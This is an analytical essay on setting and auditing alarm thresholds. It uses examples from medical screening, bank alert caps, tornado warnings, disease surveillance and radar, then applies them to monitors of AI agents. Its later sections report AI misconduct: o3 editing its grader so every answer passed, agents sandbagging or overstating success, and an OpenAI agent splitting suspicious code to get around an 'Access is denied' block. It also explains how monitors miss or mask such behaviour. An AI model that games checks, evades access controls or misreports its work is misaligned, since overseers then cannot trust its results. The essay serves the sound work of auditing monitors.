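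The reference distribution also has to be kept up to date. Public Health England's *NHS Fetal Anomaly Screening Programme Screening standards data report* (2019) describes how auditors replaced the 2000–2002 age distribution with the 2011 one. The standardized rate rose from 2.2% in 2015/16 to 2.6% in 2016/17. The raw rate rose less, from 2.7% to 2.9% (14,738 higher-chance results from 504,195 tests in 2016/17). The programme also began screening for two other conditions around that time, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the new reference. The target range had not been adjusted for the new reference population, which was older, so observed rates exceeded the range.

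The programme dropped its national standard for detection and screen-positive rates in 2021, according to Public Health England's *Updated national FASP screening standards published* (2021). The current guidance still asks laboratories to process at least 8,000 samples a year, or join a network that does, partly so that auditors can estimate the rate reliably. Even at 8,000 samples a year, a laboratory with a true rate of 2.8% could by chance alone observe a rate anywhere from about 2.3% to 3.3% over six months, or 4,000 tests.

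When a reagent batch changes the readings, laboratories correct the readings and keep the same risk cutoff. They divide each blood measurement by the median for comparable pregnancies, adjusting for factors such as weight and smoking. Rare cases have little effect on a median. In Shire and Kim's experiment, ten harmful requests among 1,000 stored ones ruined a threshold set at the top 1%. The same ten would move the median only from the 50th to about the 50.5th percentile of harmless scores.

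An operator could likewise subtract each model's median score before estimating risk. This would correct for model C's style, but not for a style that affects only the highest scores.

### Different cutoffs for men and women

Bowel-cancer screening often uses a stool test that measures traces of blood, followed by a colonoscopy if the result is positive. Stockholm and Gotland in Sweden set the cutoff at 40 micrograms per gram for women and 80 for men. Men tend to have higher readings, so the higher cutoff brings the flag rates for men and women closer together. But men also have more bowel cancer, which by itself would justify a lower cutoff. The right cutoff for men depends on how much of the difference in readings comes from healthy men.

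Researchers judge such cutoffs by counting interval cancers, which appear after a negative screening result and before the next screening. *Interval cancer after two rounds of a Swedish population-based screening program* (Ribbing Wilén and Blom, 2023) reports on 229,187 people who were invited to the second round and followed for two years. Screening found 193 cancers, and another 144, or 43% of the total, were interval cancers. Some of these may have grown after the test and so would not be errors. Judging whether the men's cutoff is too high requires comparing interval cancers between men and women, but the 43% figure combines them.

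*Interval cancers in a population-based screening program for colorectal cancer* (Ribbing Wilén, Saraste and Blom, 2022) studied the first round of screening and distinguished cancers that followed a negative stool test from those that followed a negative colonoscopy. Only the first kind can have been missed because of the cutoff. An audit of an AI monitor could similarly separate bad transcripts that raised no alarm from those that a reviewer saw and cleared.

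### When a constant flag rate is safe

Holding the flag rate constant makes sense when readings shift for reasons unrelated to the disease. Summer heat lowers IRT readings in cystic fibrosis screening without making the disease rarer, so lowering the cutoff in summer corrects for the heat. Older mothers, by contrast, have a higher calculated chance of a Down syndrome pregnancy because their real chance is higher, so adjusting the cutoff to flag the same share of mothers at every age would discard useful information.

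A change in the disease rate moves a floating cutoff less when true cases make up few of the flags. In California, only about 0.8% of flagged babies had cystic fibrosis. If the disease became ten times as common, affected babies would still make up only about 8% of those flagged, and the cutoff would hardly move. Under a fixed 1% flag rate, by contrast, 67% of model B's alarms are true, so its misconduct largely determines its threshold. Even where a floating cutoff would hardly move, the fixed-risk rule would set a lower cutoff for a disease that had become ten times as common.

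When a threshold is set to hold a fixed flag rate, each period must also contain enough flags to keep the threshold stable. Model A produces about 14,000 transcripts a day, so a 1% flag rate gives about 140 flags, far more than the four a day in a Californian laboratory. A newly released model with 300 transcripts a day would have only three, and its daily threshold would be even less stable than the laboratory's.

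Before restoring a flag rate, an operator needs to know why it changed. Screening laboratories regularly measure control samples, whose contents stay the same. If the control readings shift along with the patients' readings, the instrument is the likely cause. Stored transcripts can serve as controls when the monitor changes, but not when the monitored model changes.

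## Cases in which a rate target hid or misstated the risk

Most operators of alarm systems, unlike screening laboratories, don't later learn which cases they missed, so they can meet an alarm target for years while the risk below the threshold grows. A target hides risk when the alarm figures look normal and the people who rely on them can't see what the monitor has stopped flagging. Raising a threshold doesn't hide risk by itself, since the people responsible may know how many more bad items they will miss and accept that.

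### Alert caps at U.S. Bank

US law requires banks to look for signs of money laundering and report suspicious transactions to the government. U.S. Bank, the country's fifth largest, began using a commercial monitor called SearchSpace in April 2004. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank's parent company accepted as accurate, the monitor had two parts. The "Security Blanket" scored transactions monthly by how unusual they were for the customer, and 22 rules called Queries checked for specific patterns.

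On the vendor's advice, the bank set the Security Blanket to raise a fixed number of alerts each month, whatever their scores. It cut the number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even though the bank was growing. The usual reason given was that investigators should concentrate on the Queries, which were more likely to detect suspicious activity. That would have made sense if investigators had read all the Query alerts, but the bank also capped the six Queries that usually raised the most. In June 2013, one report listed over 57,000 customers (possibly including duplicates) with alerts about wire transfers, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

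U.S. Bank acknowledged in internal documents as early as 2005 that staffing increasingly determined its alert caps. In 2012, it had 32 investigators and more than $340 billion in assets. A fixed cap on the number of alerts is stricter than a fixed flag rate, because the share of transactions flagged falls as the bank grows.

Employees regularly investigated a sample of cases just below the caps, so they knew roughly what the caps missed. By October 2009, 17 of 47 such cases (36%) had led to a suspicious activity report. In November 2011, the employee in charge of the sampling put the rate for the past year at 30% to 80%, depending on the Query. The *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes agency, gives an average of 50%. By the rule derived earlier, a threshold at 50% risk is right only if missing a reportable case is no worse than investigating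 a harmless one.

Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank lacked the investigators to handle more alerts. In April 2012, it stopped the sampling instead. According to the minutes, this was because most of the suspicious customers would eventually cross the threshold anyway. The analysis behind this claim used a small sample, and fewer than half of the customers in it crossed the threshold. The main reason was that the sampling kept finding suspicious activity that the bank was not dealing with, and the employee who wrote the minutes deliberately left this out.

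A new anti-money-laundering officer arrived in July 2012 and ordered an end to the cap on the Security Blanket. In February 2013, the bank replaced the cap with fixed score thresholds, but chose scores that would again produce about 500 alerts a month. The monthly totals then ranged from 380 to 610. The new settings looked like ordinary raw thresholds, although their level still came from the old quota. The caps on the Queries stayed until 2014.

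The bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), had received documents in 2008 and 2010 with monthly alert targets and sampling results. But bank officials did not disclose that the caps depended on staffing, even when the OCC asked how they managed alerts. The practice came to light after February 2014, when a new OCC examiner who had once worked at the bank found evidence that it was restricting alerts.

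The OCC then required the bank to re-examine past transactions. Reviews of several six-month periods produced 24,179 additional alerts and 2,121 late reports on about $719 million of activity. FinCEN attributes 1,528 of these reports, covering over $318 million, to the suppression of alerts. Most of the others concerned high-risk customers or money transfers that the bank had not monitored.

Only about 9% of the additional alerts led to a report, a far lower share than in the samples taken just below the caps. Investigators would have had to work through about 11 alerts for each report. The bank had reason to consider that cost, but by ending the sampling it lost its best evidence on whether hiring more investigators would be worth the money.

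In February 2018, the bank's parent company agreed to a $528 million penalty. According to the prosecutors' release, *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, this consisted of a $453 million forfeiture and the $75 million penalty that the OCC (2018) had imposed on the bank. FinCEN set a $185 million penalty but required only $70 million more if the company paid the rest of the settlement. The total for all agencies was $613 million, according to MPR News' *U.S. Bank fined $613M for charges relating to money laundering protections* (2018). FinCEN also fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000.

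These penalties also covered other failures, such as late reporting on a customer later convicted of money laundering, so their size does not measure the harm done by the caps. The sampling is better evidence that the target hid risk. A high share of the cases sampled just below the limits were reportable, but the monthly alert count, which the bank itself had fixed, did not reflect them.

### Tornado warnings after 2011

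The US National Weather Service has official goals for the share of tornadoes it warns of, the time between warning and tornado, and the false alarm ratio. The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that no tornado follows, or 1 minus precision.

In *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, Brooks and Correia (2018) studied warnings from 1986 to 2016. The share of tornadoes with a warning before they began rose from 26% in 1986 to 70% in 2011, then fell to an average of 51% in 2013–2016. For tornadoes with an advance warning, the average lead time was 18.8 minutes until 2011 and 15.6 minutes from 2012. The false alarm ratio also fell.

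Brooks and Correia used signal detection theory to find out whether forecasters had become worse or only more cautious about issuing warnings. They treated the evidence for a tornado as a score and a warning as an alarm. After 2011, the yearly results moved down along roughly the same ROC curve, towards fewer false alarms and fewer detections. Forecasters were about as good as before at recognizing dangerous storms, but needed more evidence before issuing a warning.

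The exact position on the curve is uncertain because it depends on how many harmless storms forecasters considered. Brooks and Correia assumed that tornadoes made up a tenth of the cases considered. They call this figure arbitrary and say that other values would change the numbers but not the pattern.

An example with their assumptions shows the effect of raising the threshold. Suppose forecasters consider 1,000 storms, 100 of which produce tornadoes, and the average scores of the two groups are 1.2 standard deviations apart. A threshold that catches 67 tornadoes also produces 201 false warnings, a false alarm ratio of 75%. If forecasters raise the threshold until they catch only 50 tornadoes, false warnings fall to 104 and the ratio to 67%. They avoid almost six false warnings for each additional tornado they miss, so the higher threshold is better only if a miss is less than about six times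 as bad as a false warning.

Brooks and Correia link the higher threshold to calls for fewer false alarms after the tornadoes of spring 2011, particularly the one in Joplin, Missouri. They infer this link from the timing and did not study how individual forecasters made decisions. Forecasters had not faced the same pressure over severe thunderstorm warnings, and those warnings changed little in 2012, which supports the explanation. But the usual duration of tornado warnings also fell from 45 to 30 minutes in 2012. The shorter duration reduced advance warnings too, so the higher threshold does not account for the whole decline.

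Fewer false alarms may save lives if people become more willing to take shelter. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornado casualties across areas with different false alarm ratios from 1986 to 2004. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. They estimate that the fall in the national ratio over the period reduced deaths by 4% to 11%. Because false alarms and lead times affected casualties about equally, they conclude that the Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting worse detection in exchange for fewer false alarms, or the reverse.

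Their result comes from comparing places, which may also differ in ways that a regression does not capture. *Cry Wolf Effect*, based on surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, found that a county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether residents took protective action. The misses after 2011 may also have done less harm than their number suggests, because the decline was greatest for weaker tornadoes. Brooks and Correia also cite an earlier study by Simmons and Sutter in which longer lead times reduced deaths only up to about 15 minutes.

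The tornado case is therefore evidence that a threshold moved, but not that a target hid risk. Brooks and Correia could identify the change because the Weather Service recorded both kinds of error. Forecasting would have seemed to improve to someone who saw only the false alarm ratio, and to get worse to someone who saw only the share of tornadoes that had warnings.

The Weather Service's official average lead time for tornado warnings misstated what had changed. Until October 2007, the average counted the lead time as zero for any tornado without an advance warning. If every advance warning had come 18.8 minutes ahead, the average would still have risen from 4.9 minutes in 1986 to 12.5 in 2006, because a larger share of tornadoes had advance warnings. People could easily have taken the rise to mean that warnings were coming earlier.

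### An outbreak that raises its own threshold

U.S. Bank's managers and the weather forecasters chose their thresholds, but some systems recalculate them automatically from recent data. If the data include the events the system is meant to detect, those events raise the threshold for later ones. Statisticians call this contamination of the baseline.

The Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS), from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, looks for unusual rises in daily counts, such as emergency visits for fever. According to the agency's page *Early Aberration Reporting System*, it began as a way to monitor large events for bioterrorism and developed into a standard tool after September 2001. Fricker, Hegler and Dunfee (2008), in *Comparing syndromic surveillance detection methods*, give the formulas for its detectors. The simplest, C1, works as follows:

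1. Take the counts from the previous seven days.
2. Calculate their mean and standard deviation.
3. Raise an alarm if today's count is more than three standard deviations above the mean.

The moving baseline lets the threshold follow harmless seasonal changes, as a floating cutoff does in newborn screening. But a slow outbreak also enters the baseline and raises its mean and standard deviation. A second detector, C2, therefore leaves out the two most recent days and uses the seven before them. Tokars, Burkom and colleagues (2009) explain in *Enhancing Time-Series Detection Algorithms for Automated Biosurveillance* that this gap keeps the upswing of an outbreak out of the baseline.

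Suppose a clinic sees 18, 22, 20, 17, 23, 20, 20, 18 and 22 fever patients on nine ordinary days. An outbreak then brings 21 patients on the first day, and each day after that brings two more than the day before.

| Day of the outbreak | Patients | C1 threshold | C2 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| 3 | 25 | 26.5 | 26.2 |
| 4 | 27 | 28.2 | 26.5 (alarm) |
| 6 | 31 | 34.8 | 28.2 (alarm) |
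| 9 | 37 | 42.0 | 36.6 (alarm) |
| 10 | 39 | 44.0 | 40.0 |

C1 never raises an alarm, because its threshold rises faster than the number of patients. C2 raises one every day from day four to day nine, then stops even though the clinic is seeing almost twice as many patients as usual and the number is still rising. A threshold left at 26.2 would have raised an alarm every day from day four on.

A steeper rise would not trigger an alarm once it filled the baseline. If the count grows by r a day, the mean of C1's baseline is 4r below today's count and its standard deviation is 2.16r, so today's count is only 1.85 standard deviations above the mean, whatever the value of r. Under C2, the mean is 6r below today's count, which puts the count 2.78 standard deviations above it, still below the threshold of three. A steady rise can therefore set off these detectors only near its start, while the baseline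 still contains ordinary days. The gap between C2's baseline and today helps more when an outbreak accelerates. If the additional cases double every three days, today's count eventually settles at 2.6 standard deviations above the mean under C1 and 5.3 under C2.

*Comparing Aberration Detection Methods with Simulated Data* (Hutwagner, Browne and colleagues, 2005) measured the benefit of the gap on simulated outbreaks, some sudden and some gradual. C1 detected 60% of them and C2 detected 71%, and both falsely flagged about 3% to 4% of days without an outbreak. An outbreak counted as detected if the system flagged at least one of its days, so C2 would be counted as detecting the outbreak in the table even though it stops flagging it on the tenth day.

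Other methods are designed to detect sustained rises. Fricker and colleagues tested a cumulative sum method, which forecasts each day's count and adds up the amounts by which the actual counts exceed the forecasts, less a small allowance each day. Several slightly high days can together trigger an alarm even if none would alone. When the detectors were set to give false signals equally often, this method did better than the EARS detectors in every simulated scenario.

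Despite these weaknesses, C2 is the world's most widely used alerting method for disease surveillance, according to *Analytic Biosurveillance Methods for Resource-Limited Settings* (Burkom, Elbert and colleagues, 2014). It is simple and needs only nine days of past data. The paper mentions that some systems have lengthened the baseline to 28 days for more stable alerts. In Tokars and colleagues' tests on data from military clinics, a combination of changes that included a 28-day baseline raised detection of artificially added cases from 40.6% to 82.0%, while the alert rate stayed at 1% of days.

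That 1% was a flag rate, because Tokars and colleagues had not removed real outbreaks from the data they used to set their cutoffs. The comparison between methods is still fair, but a health department that kept resetting its cutoff to this rate would miss more during a long epidemic.

Animal disease researchers have tried other ways to keep outbreaks out of the baseline. *Evaluation of the application of sequence data to the identification of outbreaks* tested a four-week gap for a pig virus that can take two to three weeks to cause a visible outbreak. *Syndromic Surveillance Using Veterinary Laboratory Data* instead filtered suspected outbreaks out of past counts automatically. Filtering removes only detected outbreaks, so a rise too gradual to trigger an alarm would stay in the baseline. A longer gap makes the baseline older, so it may not reflect a recent harmless change.

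Evidence from real outbreaks is less clear. *Assessing the Early Aberration Reporting System's Ability* used records from public health clinics to test how well EARS would have detected the 2009 influenza pandemic locally. The standard version did worse than a cumulative sum method and one local variant of EARS. This was partly because of how the system defined flu-like illness, so the study does not show how much of the failure came from a contaminated baseline.

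### Strong radar targets that hide weak ones

Contamination can also come from neighbouring data rather than past data. A radar divides the area it scans into cells and measures the strength of the echo from each. Because background noise varies from place to place, many radars use a constant-false-alarm-rate (CFAR) detector, which sets a separate threshold for each cell. It aims for a fixed false-positive rate, using the surrounding cells as its calibration set and assuming that they contain only noise.

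*A Point Cloud Enhancement Method for 4D mmWave Radar Imagery* (2024) describes the common version. The detector averages the echoes in N "training cells" on both sides of the cell under test and multiplies the average by

a = N × (P^(−1/N) − 1),

where P is the desired false-positive rate. With 16 training cells and a target of 1 in 10,000, a is about 12.5. If the noise averages 1 unit, the threshold is 12.5 units, and the detector easily finds an object with an echo of 50.

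If one of the training cells contains a large object with an echo of 200, the average rises to 13.4 and the threshold to about 167, so the detector misses the smaller object. Radar engineers call this masking. Masking doesn't show up in the false-positive rate, because a higher threshold reduces false alarms.

Even a single object can raise its own threshold, because its echo spills into nearby cells. Engineers therefore leave out the cells next to the one under test, called guard cells. *Doppler-Domain Respiratory Amplification for Semi-Static Human Occupancy Detection* (2026) uses a two-dimensional map with four guard cells in each direction and 760 training cells beyond them. Guard cells also exclude a second object if it is close enough, but one slightly farther away still raises the average that sets the threshold.

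A more robust detector sorts the training cells by strength and bases the threshold on one of the ranked values instead of the average. For example, if it uses the 12th lowest of 16 values, that value still comes from noise when up to four cells contain strong objects. In simulations from *An Introduction to Radar Sliding Window Detectors* (2017), a strong second object seriously reduced detection by the averaging method and had a smaller effect on the ranked method. Without such interference, averaging performed better.

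Neither method is safe when a strong echo spreads widely. In an experiment in *Reliable Clutter Suppression for Slow-Moving Weak Target Radar Detection* (2025), both kinds of detector missed a slow-moving object in all ten scans because a stationary object nearby had a stronger echo. The slow-moving object's own echo was almost 50 times as strong as the background. The researchers knew the object was there, so the experiment clearly demonstrates masking, though in a situation they had arranged.

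Masking could also occur between AI models if an operator pooled their traffic to set a threshold. In the earlier examples, a threshold of 2.36 flags 1% of model A's traffic and catches 79% of its bad transcripts. If the operator instead flagged 1% of the combined traffic of models A and B, model B's misconduct would raise the shared threshold to about 2.5. The monitor would catch only 74% of model A's bad transcripts, although model A had not changed.

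### How common hidden risk is

Court documents and published failures cannot show how often alarm targets hide risk. U.S. Bank's caps became public after an examiner with inside knowledge asked questions, and prosecutors could describe the missed cases because the bank had once sampled them. A bank that never sampled below its threshold would have left less evidence. Other banks probably had similar limits, since FinCEN had already told the industry that it considered caps based on staffing reckless. But FinCEN does not say in its assessment how many banks used them, or how many of those missed little.

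The cases also don't show how much better another rule would have done. The late reports show what U.S. Bank missed in certain six-month periods, but a suspicious activity report isn't proof of a crime, and nobody knows how much money laundering earlier reports would have stopped. In disease surveillance, even the share of false alarms is often unknown. Burkom and colleagues note that many alerts go uninvestigated because public health departments have limited resources.

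Estimating how often a rate target hides or misstates risk would require sampling cases just below the threshold at many organizations, chosen without regard to whether anything had gone wrong. AI developers could collect comparable evidence by reviewing some of the traffic their monitors do not flag.

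## Monitors in use at AI developers and the audits that check them

AI developers use agents for much of their internal work, including safety research and model training. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how developers run monitors on those agents and have people review whatever the monitors flag. Developers have published some counts of these alarms, but readers would also need to know the threshold and how much the monitor misses to draw conclusions about how the agents behave.

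### What developers disclose

In March 2026, OpenAI published figures from monitoring its internal coding agents. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking had reviewed tens of millions of agent runs over five months. It read each conversation after it ended, including the agent's reasoning and tool use, and gave suspicious cases a category and a severity level. About 1,000 conversations raised moderate alerts, many of them because OpenAI staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misconduct such as coherent scheming.

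If "tens of millions" of runs means at least 20 million, at most about 1 run in 20,000 raised a moderate alert. The false-positive rate at that level can't have been much higher than this 0.005%, because false alarms are only some of the alerts. Reviewers received about 200 alerts a month, so alarm fatigue was probably not a serious problem. The count could be this low because the agents behaved well, or because they behaved badly and the threshold was too high to catch most of it.

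The absence of alarms at the highest level is just as hard to interpret, because the number of missed cases it could hide depends on how many the monitor catches. A monitor that catches 80% of such cases has only a 4% chance of missing both of two cases, while one that catches 10% has about a 5% chance of missing all of 28.

The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported on their own, which is some evidence that it detects misconduct well. But employees can only report what they notice, and misconduct they overlook may also be harder for a monitor to detect. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure the miss rate on open-ended real traffic.

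By October, OpenAI was using several layers of monitoring. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. If each layer forwards only the runs it flags, this cascade can lose bad runs at every stage. Three layers that each forwarded 90% of the bad runs they received would forward 73% overall. The operator can't use the later layers to measure what the probes dropped unless it also sends them a random sample of low-scoring runs.

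The same document lists three ways of checking the system: tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat it. OpenAI also publishes reports on single cases. It released six in September 2026 with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, all on unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months. Such reports can reveal kinds of misconduct that a monitor should look for, but six cases chosen for being unusual can't show how often misconduct occurs.

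Researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also published some rates, but these are design targets and test results, not the share of a particular model's live traffic that was flagged. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic set some thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, and the cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested at Google DeepMind sent about 8% of items to a language model. OpenAI's total of 1,000 alerts combines all its coding agents. None of these figures comes with a threshold for each model, so outsiders can't use them to compare two models or to work out which of the four rules a developer follows.

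### A test of AI auditors

Checking a monitor requires reading transcripts, often more than people can manage. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, after a swarm of agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long, and 1.2 million file fragments. METR spent about $400,000 to have AI models analyze this material. It warned that the models may have made errors nobody caught, and that one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing.

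Hall and Thompson measured how reliable such auditors are using agent logs that METR's human reviewers had labelled in 2025. They gave the logs to two models from METR's original test and three newer ones (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash). At a 5% false-positive rate, the best auditors caught nearly all reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on its task, and about 80% of sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. All the auditors recognized the cheating in one log where OpenAI's o3 had edited the function that graded its work so that every answer passed.

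The sandbagging result may not carry over to real use. Researchers typically produced those logs by telling a model to sabotage its task and then editing the instruction out of its reasoning, and a model that sandbagged unprompted might leave different traces. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to review the logs when given METR's original prompt. An operator who upgrades an auditor should check for refusals, since a transcript without a score can't trigger an alarm.

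OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%, and a 98% detection rate for GPT-5 on reward hacking. With that detection rate and a 5% false positive rate, precision would be 40% if about 3.3% of the transcripts were bad. The table shows how the same auditor would perform on 100,000 transcripts at this base rate and at those of models A and B.

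| Base rate | True alarms | False alarms | False alarms for each true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3% | 3,234 | 4,835 | 1.5 |
| 1% (model B) | 980 | 4,950 | 5 |
| 0.1% (model A) | 98 | 4,995 | 51 |

Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested cannot feasibly catch nearly every case of misconduct, but appear extremely useful for estimating how common it is. Their usefulness for such estimates depends on the base rate of misconduct and on how precisely the operator knows the auditor's false-positive rate.

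### Telling a change in the monitor from a change in the model

Suppose the developer of model A updates the model and its monitor in the same week, and alarms rise from about 1,080 to 2,510. An auditor who has kept the old monitor and a week of the old model's transcripts can score both weeks of transcripts with both monitors.

| | Old model's transcripts | New model's transcripts |
|---|---|---|
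| Old monitor | 1,080 | 1,790 |
| New monitor | 1,760 | 2,510 |

In this example, the new monitor scores every transcript 0.2 higher than the old one, and the new model misbehaves as often as model B. On the old transcripts, the new monitor raises 680 more alarms than the old one, an increase that can only come from the monitor because the transcripts are the same. The old monitor raises 710 more alarms on the new transcripts than on the old ones, so the change in transcripts explains that part of the increase. The remaining 40 alarms appear only when both change.

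The old transcripts serve as a fixed reference set. The auditor can detect a change in the monitor with a smaller set by comparing scores as well as counting alarms. If the new monitor scores every transcript 0.2 higher, the rise would show in all 1,000 scores from a set of 1,000 harmless transcripts, but the number of alarms would increase only from about 10 to about 17, which could easily be mistaken for chance. If the set also contains labelled bad transcripts, the auditor can check whether the detection rate has changed.

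An operator should rescore the reference set regularly, even when nobody has announced a change, because a language-model reviewer's scores can change when its provider updates the underlying model. For a probe, the auditor can store the old model's activations along with the text. Running a new probe on the stored activations tests only the probe, while running the stored text through the new model also tests how that model represents the text.

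If the reference scores have not changed, the monitor probably did not cause a rise in alarms. Even so, the rise may not mean that the model behaves worse. With the old monitor, model C's style would have raised alarms to 3,480 without any additional misconduct. Giving the old and new models the same tasks rules out a change in user requests as the cause, but only labelling transcripts can show whether the models differ in style or in conduct.

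Sometimes an agent's instructions contribute to the behavior that triggers an alarm. IT Brief UK describes an OpenAI agent that met an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it, including splitting up a suspicious piece of code so that no single step looked wrong. The alarm correctly flagged the agent's conduct, but OpenAI concluded that the wording of its own developer prompt had encouraged it. After OpenAI revised the prompt, similar incidents became rarer but did not stop.

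Different users can also produce very different alarm rates under the same monitor. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) applied the same language-model judges to coding sessions from the public SWE-chat dataset and from the research organization Transluce. One judge, which checked whether agents weakened the review or monitoring of their work without permission, found severe cases in 1.9% of 4,990 SWE-chat sessions and 0.0% of 3,671 Transluce sessions. The other, which checked whether agents overstated their success, found severe cases in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of Transluce sessions.

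These figures are flag rates, so some of the cases may be false alarms. The first judge's 0.0% means it flagged at most one of the 3,671 Transluce sessions, which suggests a false-positive rate below about 0.13% on that traffic. If the rate was equally low on SWE-chat, at most about seven of the roughly 95 severe cases there were false alarms. But Tehabsim and colleagues found that a false-positive rate can rise sharply with new users, so the judge may have made more mistakes on SWE-chat.

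Zhang also warns against comparing different models' rates, because each model handled a different, non-random part of the sessions. A developer whose models serve different customers has the same problem, since a difference in alarm rates may come from the customers. A reference set won't show this because it never changes.

### Sampling transcripts that raised no alarm

Reviewers who read only flagged transcripts can measure a monitor's precision but not how many bad transcripts it misses. At a 1% false-positive rate, the monitor in the earlier examples misses 20 of model A's 100 bad transcripts a week and 200 of model B's 1,000. An auditor can estimate the number of misses by having someone label a random sample of the unflagged transcripts.

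A 5% sample contains about 4,950 transcripts from model A and 4,910 from model B. On average, 1 of the model A transcripts and 10 of the model B transcripts will be bad. The auditor multiplies the number of bad transcripts found by 20 to estimate how many the monitor missed. For model B, the sample will usually contain between 4 and 16 bad transcripts, so the estimate will usually fall between 80 and 320.

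For model A, the weekly result depends mostly on chance. The sample contains no bad transcripts 36% of the time, one 38% of the time and two or more 26% of the time. With 80 true alarms, the auditor would estimate a detection rate of 100%, 80% or at most 67%, respectively, even though the monitor was the same. Combining ten weeks of samples would give about ten missed cases, as many as one week gives for model B, but only if neither the model nor the monitor changed over those weeks.

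Few operators can have people read nearly 5,000 transcripts a week to find one bad one, but an AI auditor could screen them first. At the 5% false-positive rate from Hall and Thompson's test, the auditor would flag about 250 harmless transcripts, plus the bad one if detected. People would then read only the flagged transcripts, which is about 95% fewer.

If an AI auditor overlooks the same transcripts as the monitor, the sample will seem to show that the monitor misses nothing. Karne found that monitors tended to overlook the same harmful requests as the model they protected, and METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that a reviewing model can be persuaded by an agent's own account of what it did. People should therefore read part of the sample without AI help, including transcripts that the AI auditor cleared.

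An auditor can find more misses with the same effort by sampling just below the threshold, as U.S. Bank once did. About 17 of model A's 20 missed transcripts score within one point below the threshold, along with about 8,200 harmless ones. An auditor who reads 4,950 transcripts from this band would find about ten misses instead of one. Since that is 60% of the band, each miss found represents about 1.7 misses in the band.

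But such a sample leaves out bad transcripts with low scores, which matter most when a monitor has a blind spot. Suppose model A produced another 100 bad transcripts a week that the monitor scored like harmless work. Nearly all would pass without an alarm, and only about eight would fall in the band. A 5% sample of all unflagged transcripts would contain about five of them each week, enough to reveal the problem. It is therefore better to divide the reading between the band and everything below it, and to weight each case according to the chance that the auditor would have read it.

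Privacy can make it harder to audit a random sample of interactions. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI's monitoring system shows people only the interactions that look problematic, which limits how much of employees' work others read. A random audit requires an exception to that rule or a wider role for AI auditors.

Users' responses can also help find cases that a monitor missed. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, proposes having a reasoning model examine these responses to detect and diagnose unanticipated failures. This method doesn't depend on the monitor's scores, so it can find failures that the monitor consistently misses. However, it can't give a miss rate, because users don't notice or react to every failure.

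### Estimating the base rate from the flag rate

If nobody has labelled any live transcripts, an operator can still estimate the base rate from the number of alarms. The flag rate equals f + b·(d − f), as shown earlier, where b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. Solving for b gives

b = (flag rate − f) / (d − f).

Epidemiologists use this method, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. At a 1% false-positive rate and 80% detection, model A's flag rate is 1.079%. Subtracting the false-positive rate leaves 0.079%, and dividing by 79%, the detection rate minus the false-positive rate, gives the correct base rate of 0.1%. The same calculation for model B, with a flag rate of 1.79%, gives a base rate of 1%.

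The formula works only if the operator has the right values for f and d. The table shows what an operator who assumes that f is 1% and d is 80% would estimate when one of those values is wrong.

| True rates | Estimate for model A (correct: 0.1%) | Estimate for model B (correct: 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 0.10% | 1.00% |
| False-positive rate is 1.1% | 0.23% | 1.13% |
| False-positive rate is 0.9% | −0.03% | 0.87% |
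| Detection rate is 40% | 0.05% | 0.49% |

An error of 0.1 percentage points in the false-positive rate moves any base-rate estimate by about 0.13 points. That is small relative to model B's base rate but larger than model A's. If the true false-positive rate is 1.1% for both models, model A's estimated base rate more than doubles, and model B appears to misbehave about five times as often as model A instead of ten times. If the true rate is 0.9%, model A's estimate is negative.

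To estimate model A's base rate with an error of at most half its true value, the operator must know the false-positive rate to within 0.04 percentage points. By Berlin's planning rule, this takes a calibration set of about 256,000 harmless transcripts, more than model A produces in two weeks. For model B, about 2,600 would be enough. Even if the operator knew model A's false-positive rate exactly, weekly estimates of the base rate would range from about 0.02% to 0.18%, because the number of false alarms varies by chance.

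A wrong detection rate distorts comparisons less. In the last row of the table, the monitor detects half as much as the operator assumes, so both estimates are about half of what they should be, but model B still appears ten times as bad as model A. The comparison holds only if the detection rate is off by the same factor for both models, and one model's misconduct may well be harder to detect.

Detection rates are hard to establish because developers have few real examples of serious misconduct and instead test monitors on invented transcripts of agents causing harm. *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how testers produced the transcripts. AISI says that showing such transcripts resemble harmful activity in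 real use is a difficult, unsolved problem.

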